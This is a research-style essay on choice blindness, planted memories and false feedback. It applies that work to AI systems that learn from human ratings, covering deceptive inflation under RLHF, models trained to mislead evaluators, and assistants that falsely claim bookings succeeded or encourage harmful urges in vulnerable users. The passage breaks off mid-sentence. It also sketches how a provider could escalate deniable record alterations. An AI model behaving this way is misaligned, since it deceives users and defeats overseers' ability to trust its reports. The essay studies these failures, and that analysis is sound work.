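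Most participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some reasons applied only to the new photograph, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Others applied only to the original, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman mentioned the smile of the woman they had picked. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped judged the explanations given after a swap to be as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest.

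A provider who keeps the order records can do something similar without sleight of hand, by showing a client a record of an order she never placed and asking her why she wanted it.

Some people who accept a false record of their answers also go on to misremember them. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered some of the answers people had given on a questionnaire. Of the altered answers that participants accepted, 68% had shifted toward the alteration in a later memory test, while 19% of unaltered answers changed between the questionnaire and the test. However, participants who accepted alterations may have had weaker memories to begin with.

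### Whether the next choice changes

It is hard to show that one choice affects the next, because a choice also reveals what the person already liked. Suppose people rate some paintings, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen painting's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. This could happen even if choosing didn't change their taste, because ratings are imprecise, and someone who picks one of two equally rated paintings probably liked it a little more all along. Chen and Risen found in 2010 that the same pattern appears when people give both ratings before they choose.

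*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem because chance determines which photograph people believe they picked. Forty people, mostly students, chose between faces in 15 pairs, and in three of the pairs the researchers secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. The participants then chose again from all the pairs, this time with no swaps. They picked the same face as before 93% of the time in the unswapped pairs used for comparison, but only 57% of the time in the swapped pairs.

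When participants had not noticed the swap, they repeated their original choice 44% of the time, compared with 83% when they had noticed. That gap probably overstates the deception's effect, because people with weak preferences may be more likely both to miss a swap and to change their minds. The comparison of 93% with 57% does not have this problem, because it includes every swap, noticed or not.

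The swap also gave participants longer to look at the rejected face, and people tend to like what they have seen more of. In a second experiment, 20 people went through the swaps without the ratings and repeated their choice in 83% of unswapped pairs and 62% of swapped ones. Another 20 held a photograph from each pair for ten seconds, knowing whether it was the one they had picked. They repeated their choice 88% of the time after holding the chosen face and 78% after holding the rejected one, a difference that could be due to chance. Extra looking may explain a little of the effect, but it cannot explain all of it.

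People's later preferences seem to depend on whether they believe they made the choice. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, participants chose blindly between two faces they liked equally, and afterwards rated the one they had supposedly picked higher. Conversely, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people rejected outcomes they wanted if they had reached them through a wrong movement, and that this changed their later preferences.

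### How long the change lasts

In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the face experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Participants objected on the spot to 17% of the swaps, close to the figure in the original experiment. They rated every face later the same day, and 25 of them rated the faces again about 16 days later. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher they rated the face they had picked than the one they had turned down.

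| Type of pair | Same day | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chose and gave no reasons | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Participant gave reasons for the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Participant gave reasons for a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, the swap weakened people's preference for the face they originally picked. Two weeks later this effect had gone, although a study with 25 people could easily miss a small effect.

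Other effects have lasted much longer. Johansson and colleagues describe work by Sharot and colleagues in which people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to read, when the screen had shown only nonsense symbols. People still raised their ratings of the destinations they believed they had chosen, and some of these changes were present up to three years later.

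Political opinions are a harder test, since people usually hold them for years. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 140 people at Lund University marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as having the Swedish state take over elementary schools from local councils. Software then moved two of each participant's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and an experimenter went over those two and two unaltered answers with the participant. Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones. They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about six days.

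When people accepted a false answer, their opinion moved toward it by about 22 points more on a 100-point scale than when they corrected the answer. About 13 points of this shift remained at the second follow-up. Having to give reasons for the false answer, instead of just confirming it, added about 10 points to the immediate shift. A second experiment by the same researchers, with 232 people, produced very similar figures.

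Participants were more likely to correct an altered answer if they had held their original view strongly and confidently, so the alterations they accepted were to views they held less firmly from the start. A fairer comparison is between all the altered answers, corrected or not, and the unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which to alter. By that measure, the shift was about 13 points within minutes and 5 after a week in the first experiment, and 12 and 7 in the second.

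The effect looks clearer in the share of answers that changed sides. When accepted and corrected answers are combined, about 26% of altered answers in the first experiment were on the other side of the scale a week later, compared with 12% of unaltered ones. In the second experiment, the figures were 27% and 17%.

Survey answers do not commit people to acting on them, and results on voting are less consistent. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's replies on the issues that divided the two main coalitions in a Swedish general election. Participants noticed at most 22% of the changes, and the researchers reported that voting intentions shifted. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the method in Argentina, in person and online, and found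 no change in voting intentions. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that false feedback can make people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

### Noticing the swap and saying nothing

Participants may notice a swap and keep quiet about it. Moore and Haggard raised this possibility in 2006, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested it in two computer experiments with 64 people. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and eight times the computer showed them the one they had not chosen as if it were their choice. They objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and asked the participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair.

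Participants picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and very rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Even when they said nothing, their pupils had also widened at the wrong photographs, as pupils do when people are surprised. Ten participants never objected during the experiment, and nine of them explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like most of the earlier work, and its results are harder to interpret. The 23 participants later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not objected to. But they also failed to pick out almost half of the swaps they had objected to aloud. Many participants may therefore have noticed a swap and then forgotten which pair it was. Their pupils again widened at swaps they did not mention.

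Johansson and colleagues had already responded to the objection that participants were only being polite, citing then-unpublished pupil measurements that showed no surprise at undetected swaps. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a 2023 study by Pärnamets and colleagues in which pupils widened at unreported swaps, though less than at reported ones. Pärnamets and colleagues attributed this to mental effort and concluded that participants were unaware of the swap.

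The other reply was that swaps changed later choices much less when people had detected them. This counts against the idea that everyone was knowingly playing along, but some may have been, because anyone who noticed a swap and never mentioned it was counted as not having detected it. Some participants in the 2025 experiments seem to have looked at the wrong photograph and changed their minds. Their preferences would really have changed, but without any false belief about what they had chosen.

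Whether people report a swap also depends on who makes it. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*) gave participants hints about whether the experimenter was competent. People reported the mismatch more often when the experimenter seemed unreliable. A client who trusts her provider may therefore notice that she was given the wrong product and accept it anyway. The provider makes the sale whether or not she notices, but if she does, she can still complain later or go elsewhere.

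Low stakes probably explain part of the effect, since choosing between two photographs of strangers has no lasting consequences. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. In the paper's own experiment, raising the stakes with a better chance of winning a 50-euro voucher made no clear difference, but participants without that incentive were already well motivated. Low stakes cannot explain the whole effect, because the Lund participants left about half of the false answers about their own political opinions uncorrected.

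### Planted memories of food

In another series of experiments, Bernstein, Loftus and colleagues suggested to adults that a food had made them ill in childhood or that they had loved it the first time they tried it. *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories* summarizes the results. People who came to believe that hard-boiled eggs, dill pickles, strawberry ice cream, vodka or rum had once made them ill said they were less interested in having them again. People who came to believe that they had loved asparagus said they liked it more. (Whether it is acceptable to improve somebody's diet in this way is an ethical question.)

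Those results concern what people said they would like to eat, but another study measured how much they ate. People who had come to believe that spoiled peach yoghurt had made them ill as children ate less peach yoghurt the following week, in a taste test that seemed unrelated to the first session.

The evidence that these people had acquired a memory is weaker. According to *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, only a minority responded strongly to false feedback about food. Participants' confidence that the event had happened rarely rose above the middle of the scale. The review suggests that many became less sure that the event had never happened but did not come to believe that it had. A person might avoid egg salad because she thinks it may once have made her ill, even though she doesn't remember that happening.

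Pezdek and Freyd object that the method probably works only for foods that people eat rarely and find unappealing, such as those that smell bad or taste sour. Consistent with this, suggestions about chocolate chip cookies and strawberry ice cream raised confidence much less than suggestions about egg salad. But according to the review, suggestions that people had loved asparagus and suggestions that they had hated it both changed their confidence substantially. Selection is also a problem, since people who already dislike a food may find it easier to believe that it once made them ill.

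Psychologists have long disagreed about planted memories of whole events, such as getting lost in a shopping centre as a child, and what they imply for court testimony. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* mentions research suggesting that traumatic memories may be more open to distortion than others because people return to them more often. If so, a provider could make a client's memory of an event less reliable just by getting her to go over it repeatedly.

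### Conversations with chatbots

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports that language-model chatbots increased false memories in witness interviews. This supports the first of the three claims, that a memory can change, but it does not show that a witness with a false memory would go on to make a different choice.

People also lose track of what a chatbot contributed, even if nobody is trying to mislead them. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people thought up ideas for a series of problems and wrote a sentence about each idea. They had a chatbot's help with some of the ideas and sentences but not others. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. They were less accurate if they had used the chatbot, especially when it had helped with only the idea or only the sentence. They also tended to be overconfident.

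Misremembering who suggested an option could affect later choices, because people in the face experiments came to prefer the faces they believed they had chosen. A client who remembers her adviser's suggestion as her own idea might come to prefer it in the same way. An experiment could test this by tracking people's later decisions and their memory of who suggested what.

Long conversations may also strengthen false beliefs. On one theory, a user mentions a delusional idea, the chatbot agrees, the user becomes more convinced and the cycle repeats. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that earlier evidence could not rule out a simpler possibility, that the user's beliefs would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot replied. A transcript full of agreement does not show that the agreement strengthened the delusion, since delusions often persist when contradicted. This work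 concerns beliefs about the world rather than memories of past events, but if a client's memories changed over months of talking to a provider, it would be similarly unclear whether the provider's replies had changed them.

### What happens when the trick is repeated

The experimenters met each participant once or twice and earned nothing from the choices they changed, so none of these experiments involves a provider who alters memories over many dealings for its own gain. The closest evidence, from sessions with several swaps, suggests that repetition makes the deception harder to sustain.

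In the first experiment in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, the odds that a participant would object nearly doubled from one swap to the next. In the second, they rose by about half. Taya and colleagues found that the change came from people who had already caught a swap, who were much more likely to catch the next one. Detection did not improve with practice among everyone else. Johansson and colleagues had already allowed for this effect in 2005 by repeating their analysis without the trials that followed a participant's first detection, because by then the person was suspicious.

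The Lund experiments give a rough idea of the risk to a provider that falsifies its clients' records. For every 100 false answers, participants corrected about 50, and 10 to 14 extra opinions had changed sides a week later. At those rates, clients would correct between three and five alterations for each opinion that was still changed after a week. If clients left for good the first time they found an alteration, falsifying records would be a poor way to make money.

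But clients who notice an alteration may not realise it was deliberate. In the 2025 experiments, most of the people who objected to only some of the swaps said they had kept quiet about the others because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. A provider could use this by starting with a small alteration that looks like a mistake. If the client points it out, he can apologise and never try again with her, but if she lets it pass, he can make a larger alteration later, when her choice is worth more to him.

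## Wish-granters that control how the result appears

The researchers in Lund had to get people to accept false answers that they could check against their own memories. A provider that carries out requests, such as a genie in a story, a builder or a software assistant, can often deceive a client more easily, because she may know the result only from what the provider lets her see.

### The Outcome Pump and its Regret Button

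Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a stated condition holds. If the user asks for heads and tosses a coin, she sees heads, because every history with tails resets. She can also set a separate reset probability for each outcome, which changes the odds as follows (∝ means "is proportional to"):

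new P(outcome) ∝ old P(outcome) × (1 − reset probability)

The device has no mind and makes no plans. If it resets with 99% probability after heads and 1% probability after tails, a fair coin ends up tails 99 times in 100.

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and her mother is trapped in a burning building. The user holds up a photograph of her mother and sets the reset probability to fall as her mother gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her mother's body high into the air, which meets the request because it moves her mother away from the centre.

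The device has a Regret Button for such cases. Every wish automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any history in which the user presses it. Almost none of those histories continue, so she almost never remembers pressing it, although nobody has altered her memory. The histories that do continue include some in which the result pleases her and some in which it horrifies her but something stops her from pressing the button. In the story, a falling, burning beam kills the user as she reaches for the button.

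Suppose one user's wishes would turn out well 80% of the time without the button, and another's only 5%. After a bad result, each user would press the button 99% of the time, and something would stop her the other 1%. For simplicity, assume every press causes a reset.

| Out of 1,000 possible histories | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | 800 | 50 |
| Bad result, she presses (reset) | 198 | 940.5 |
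| Bad result, something stops her | 2 | 9.5 |
| Share of continuing histories that are bad | 0.2% | 16% |

Neither user ever remembers pressing the button. If it were an ordinary complaint button, the second user would press it after about 94 of her first 100 wishes and soon throw the device away. With the Regret Button, her record looks the same as the first user's, so she can't tell from the absence of regret which kind of device she has. Her chance of an accident that stops her from pressing has also risen from about 1% to 16%.

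The button still helps her, because it cuts the share of bad results from 95% to 16%. But the size of that reduction depends on how often something stops her from pressing it. If half of the bad results also disabled her, as explosions might, about 90% of the continuing histories would be bad.

Falling beams are rare, but people often don't complain because they don't know anything has gone wrong. A user who wrongly believes her wish succeeded won't press the button either. The device is therefore more likely to produce histories in which she happens to be deceived, even though nothing in it aims to deceive her. Its record ends up like that of the salesman who erased each refusal and called again.

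### Oracles, genies and previews

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes AI systems by how they would serve people. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, an *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* acts on its own in the world, possibly toward distant goals. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle, and one member of the group suggested industrial robots as everyday examples of genies and automated trading systems as examples of sovereigns. Genies and sovereigns differ only slightly, and each of the three types could more or less do the others' work.

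A genie might also offer a preview, describing what it will do so that the client can confirm or cancel the plan. Unlike the Regret Button, a preview comes before any harm is done and lets the client remember the times she said no.

How much a preview protects her depends on who decides what it shows. Suppose a plan has 20 consequences, she would hate three of them, and she has time to look at five. If an independent party picks the five at random, she has a 60% chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones, and if she has time for ten, the chance rises to 89%. But a genie that gains from her approval can show her five good consequences every time without showing her anything false.

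The wisher would do better to ask her own questions, or to bind the genie to show the consequences she is most likely to object to, than to treat gaps in the preview as bad news. The genie would still prepare the preview but would no longer choose what to include. The client could treat her adviser's silence about an audited report as bad news because she knew to expect that report. A preview of a large plan has to leave out nearly everything, so an omission is no sign of trouble.

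Even an honest genie may not know what to show its client in a preview. *Superintelligence 15* points out that a genie with a mistaken idea of the client's values would not know which details would upset her. A preview therefore helps most when the genie knows about something that might bother the client but is unsure how she would judge it.

### A damp wall and a second wish

A client asks a granter to cure a damp wall. He can find the leak and mend it, which works with probability 0.6. A failed repair leaves a visible stain, so she approves the job only if it works. Alternatively, he can seal the wall and paint over the stain. The wall then turns out dry with probability 0.3, because some leaks stop by themselves, and she approves with probability 0.9. (She approves whenever the wall is dry, and often when it is still wet underneath.)

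A granter who wants approval will paint. Selection can produce the same result without any granter intending it. Suppose an agency hands out work in proportion to past approvals. The ratio of painters to menders then grows by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 in each round. If one granter in 100 is a painter at the start, painters are in the majority after 12 rounds.

The client's second wish is for wooden panelling on the wall, which is worth 4 to her if the wall is dry and −6 if it is wet, because the wood rots. She orders it whenever she has approved the first job.

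| Out of 100 damp walls | Mending | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| Walls that end up dry | 60 | 30 |
| Jobs she approves | 60 | 90 |
| Approved walls that are still wet | 0 | 60 |
| Her total gain from the panelling | +240 | −240 |

The granter may fit the panelling exactly as she asked. She still loses, because her second wish rests on a false belief about the first, much as the old man in the hag's tale kept asking for something he had already wished away. The panelling also covers the wall, so she will take longer to discover the leak.

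A more careful client would ask how likely an approved wall is to be dry. If all granters mend, the answer is 1, and if all of them paint, it is 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3. If half of them paint, it is

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.6

At 0.6, the panelling is worth 0 to her on average. Once more than half of granters are painters, she should not build anything on a job she has approved.

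Inspections can change what the granter does. Suppose she pays a surveyor to open up a share *c* of the finished walls, and approves those only if they are dry. Painting then earns approval with probability 0.9 − 0.6*c*, so she has to check half of the walls before mending earns approval as often as painting. If the granter also loses five approvals for each hidden leak the surveyor finds, checking about 7% is enough.

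### Ratings from people who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same problem in AI systems that learn from human ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Training then pushes the system toward behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Earlier theory assumed that the raters see everything that happened, but this paper considers raters who see only part of it.

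Let *s* be what actually happened, *o* what the rater observes and G(*s*) how good it really was. The rater has to guess what happened, and gives each possibility *s*′ a probability B(*s*′ | *o*). If *s* fully determines *o*, training treats *s* as if its value were

G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s*′ | *o*) × G(*s*′)

G_obs is how good the outcome looks to the rater. Training therefore favours the system with the highest average G_obs, which may not have the highest average G.

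Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both by comparison with the system that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate the system's results by more on average, and the system looks better to them.
- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the system's results by less on average, but the results are worse.

They prove that if training picks a system that isn't truly best, and no truly best system would look equally good, the chosen system must show at least one of these faults. The following identity explains why:

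average G_obs − average G = average overestimate − average underestimate

The chosen system looks better than the best one but is worse, so its left-hand side is larger. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. In the damp-wall example, painting has an average G_obs of 0.9 and an average G of 0.3. The whole gap of 0.6 is overestimation, so painting is a case of deceptive inflation.

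Their main examples involve an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. In one, the assistant can hide error messages. When the log shows nothing about an installation, the rater doesn't know whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, the assistant learns during training to hide errors.

In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. The assistant can produce a long log that proves it succeeded, but the user would rather not read one. If the rater is too suspicious when there is no message, training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour going over last week's work in detail with her adviser, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps. A client who responds to the first fault by distrusting everything she can't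 see may therefore get long proofs of success that she doesn't want.

The gap would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, like the client who knows her adviser's disclosure rule. Real raters don't know this, but the designers of the training might account for what raters can't see. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour. When Lang and colleagues gave the training an exact model of the rater's beliefs, the system learned it in three of the four, although they attribute one of those successes to luck.

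In the fourth, the system continued to hide errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the ratings can't show how much the rater would mind errors being hidden. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't settle this.

Their model also leaves out the power many providers have to directly affect what people see, because it assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world. They mention, but don't analyse, an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures her they are growing when they are not.

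### Experiments on misleading the rater

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

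The question-answering model went through two versions of the training, one with a reward model built from human judgements of similar answers and the other with a general reward model built from people's preferences between chatbot replies. Programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. The last two columns show how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
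|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. After training, some wrong answers included invented statistics. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and their code was harder to read.

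Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who tried to build on this work, argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training code may explain much of the result. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the time they lacked the information needed to answer the question. It also left the story out of the reward model's input entirely. When the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the model can improve its score only by sounding convincing.

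Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer model, changed the instructions and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased in ways that reduced accuracy.

However, cutting the stories can't be the whole explanation. When they restored the cuts and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

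Wen and colleagues said they left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators also have to judge with limited information. Their measurements still show that people accepted more wrong outputs from these trained models, but the measurements are weak evidence that ordinary training would have the same effect, especially for questions about passages.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, when companies trained on feedback from users. User feedback differs from the ratings of paid evaluators, partly because a model usually knows something about the user and nothing about the evaluator.

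In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users played by other language models. Over several rounds, it learned from conversations that these users had given a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

In one setting, a user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool always fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a thumbs down if the assistant mentions it. The assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

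In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Only some rewarded replies that encouraged these urges. Even when those users made up only 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. A reviewer who read conversations with 50 random users would have a 36% chance of seeing none from this group. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often failed to detect the change.

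Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but could make the model look safer on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model learned to talk users out of travelling, a subtler behaviour, instead of lying to them.

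These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to show what a longer relationship would add. The experiment therefore doesn't cover a second request that depends on the first lie, such as when a user who believes she has a ticket asks the assistant to book a hotel.

### Rating the result after it has happened

The client with the damp wall could wait for a wet winter before giving her approval. If every hidden leak shows by then, painting earns approval only 30% of the time and mending 60%, so selection favours menders.

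In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built this idea into training. Their main setting is an online shop where a chatbot can see the features of three products and the customer can't. Her score is −1 if she buys a product that lacks what she needs and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable product, her score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by what she paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

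A language model simulated the customers and raters in training. When they rated the chatbot right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their true scores fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did.

The alternative was to simulate what happened after the purchase and show it to the rater before she gave her rating, so she learned whether the television had 8K resolution. Satisfaction and true scores then rose together, and the true scores ended above zero. Liang and colleagues also report that the method improved results and satisfaction in a study with human participants.

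The method works because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said. If the chatbot exaggerates, the rater still sees the same television, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can even come from the AI system's own model of the world, errors included, as long as the conversation can't influence it. A preview would need the same independence. A genie could supply the forecasting model if it could not adjust the forecast to win approval for its plan.

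Waiting to judge a result doesn't help if the granter also controls what the client sees later. Panelling, for example, may hide a damp wall even through a wet winter. And some results, such as those of a pension plan, take so long to appear that the client has to make her next request before she sees them.

### A granter that understands the wish

An obvious objection is that these failures come from stupid or literal-minded granters, since anyone who hears "get my mother out of the building" knows that she should come out alive. *Superintelligence 15* mentions the hope that a genie would try to understand and obey the client's intentions instead of her exact words.

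But an agent can understand an intention without acting on it. In a 2024 preface, Yudkowsky says his story is about the complexity of human values, which matters for what a powerful system would have to *want*, and he rejects the reading that it is about what AI systems can understand or predict. The painter may know that the client wants a dry wall and still paint because approval earns him work. Knowing her better even helps him, because he can predict where she will look.

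The experiments by Williams and colleagues fit this pattern. The trained model distinguished users who would reward bad advice from those who wouldn't, and used this to win approval. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

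The objection is partly right, because better understanding can also make a granter better at the real task. If it raises the chance of a successful repair from 0.6 to 0.8, painting is still more likely to win approval, at 0.9. If it raises the chance to 0.95, even a granter who cares only about approval will mend the wall. The results of Chandna and colleagues support this, since their model became more accurate once it had the means to find the right answer. A granter therefore has the most reason to conceal when a request is hard to carry out but easy to fake.

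A granter that wanted what the client wants would have no reason to paint over a leak to win her approval. It could still have other reasons to hide information, which is a separate problem. But the client can't identify such a granter by how satisfied she is, because a granter that paints over leaks gets more approvals than one that honestly mends them. She can learn more from the surveyor's report, as long as the granter neither chooses the surveyor nor decides which walls to open.

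## Oracles whose answers change what happens

A client might switch to an oracle, which only answers questions, after an agent that carries out requests has hidden problems instead of fixing them. The oracle still changes events, because people usually ask questions in order to act on the answers.

Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, describes a teacher who warns a student that she is likely to fail an exam. She studies harder and passes, so the warning turns out false because she listened to it. A *self-fulfilling prediction* works the other way and comes true because somebody announced or used it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, retell the best-known case, an experiment from 1968. Researchers told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable progress. In fact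 they had picked the names at random, about one pupil in five. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more on an IQ test than the others. (King and Mertens also cite a review that warns against overstating such effects.)

An answer also influences the next question. A client who hears that a job in a quiet town would suit her then asks about house prices there. If the oracle's reward depends on its accuracy over all her questions, and quiet towns are easier to forecast than cities, recommending the town raises its reward.

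### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting machine whose makers want it to be as accurate as possible. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* sorts the concerns raised in the story into several kinds and looks for real cases.

The machine's answers shape events. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people buy them and they rise. Several forecasts might each come true if announced. Herbert Simon pointed this out about election forecasts in 1954. He argued that a pollster can always find a forecast that the result will confirm and that leaves the winner unchanged. But publishing a different forecast might make the other candidate win and still turn out to be accurate.

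The machine also scores better when people behave predictably, so it benefits from answers that make their lives more regular, whether or not this is good for them. A character in the story thinks of a future that would be very easy to predict, Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever.

In prediction markets, where people bet on events, a trader can profit by betting on something unlikely and then bringing it about or making others believe it is coming. In 2017 an unknown pollster published an apparently fake poll that showed the singer Kid Rock leading a sitting senator in Michigan by 30% to 26%. The day after it appeared, the price of a share in the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, so anyone who knew about the poll in advance could have profited. The pollster denied trying to move the market, and a political scientist who looked into it thought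 mischief was the main motive. Kid Rock later said he would seriously consider running.

The last risk in the story comes from training, which keeps whatever parts of the machine improve its forecasts. A part that also steers people toward some other end can survive if its useful forecasts outweigh the errors its steering causes.

An oracle can change what people do without anyone intending it to. In a comment on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* by John_Maxwell (2019), Demski imagines someone who often asks an oracle what she is going to do and tends to do what it says. Suppose that, left alone, she would go running on 60% of evenings, and that the oracle always answers "running". Each month she follows it as often as it was right the month before, and on the other evenings she does what she would have done anyway. She then runs on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84% of evenings in the first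 month, 94% in the second and 97% in the third. Demski says that the person and the oracle together carry out an optimization that neither was carrying out alone.

John_Maxwell doubts that a predictor would look for self-fulfilling answers by default. He expects it to model itself as just another object in the world, with no information about which forecast it is about to make. Lukas Finnveden replied that training could produce such answers anyway. If a system's forecasts affect the data later used to grade it, training favors versions that happen to find self-fulfilling answers, because they score better. He agreed that the problem probably wouldn't arise if developers trained the system only on data that its forecasts could not affect and then stopped training. But the system would then stop learning from new events.

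### When the best score goes to a false forecast

Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she really believes. With the squared-error rule, a common example, her penalty for giving an event probability *q* is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. The guarantee assumes that her forecast does not affect the event.

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability *q* of a petrol shortage next week. The higher the figure, the more drivers rush to fill their tanks, so the true chance of a shortage is

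*f*(*q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*

The only forecast that is still true after people have read it is 0.5. The expected penalty has two parts:

expected squared error = (*q* − *f*(*q*))² + *f*(*q*)(1 − *f*(*q*))

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and the second measures how unpredictable the shortage remains.

| Announced chance | True chance | Error from a false forecast | Error from unpredictability | Total |
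|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast scores worst, so an oracle that maximizes accuracy will exaggerate. It will announce either that a shortage is certain, which makes the chance of one 80%, or that a shortage is impossible, which makes the chance 20%. Both announcements score the same, so the scoring rule gives the oracle no reason to choose the one that will probably leave drivers able to buy petrol.

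The oracle would do best to forecast honestly here if drivers reacted less strongly. If the chance were 0.3 + 0.4*q*, the honest forecast of 50% would have the lowest error, but only because it is exactly 50%. If the chance were 0.24 + 0.2*q*, the honest forecast would be 30%, but the oracle would do best to announce 23%, which would make the true chance 29%.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no proper scoring rule avoids the problem in general. For every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which exactly one forecast is honest and a different one scores better. If the relation between forecasts and events is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relations, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome zero probability. In the paper's simulations with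 squared error, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%.

In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability *q* of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true chance of a run is

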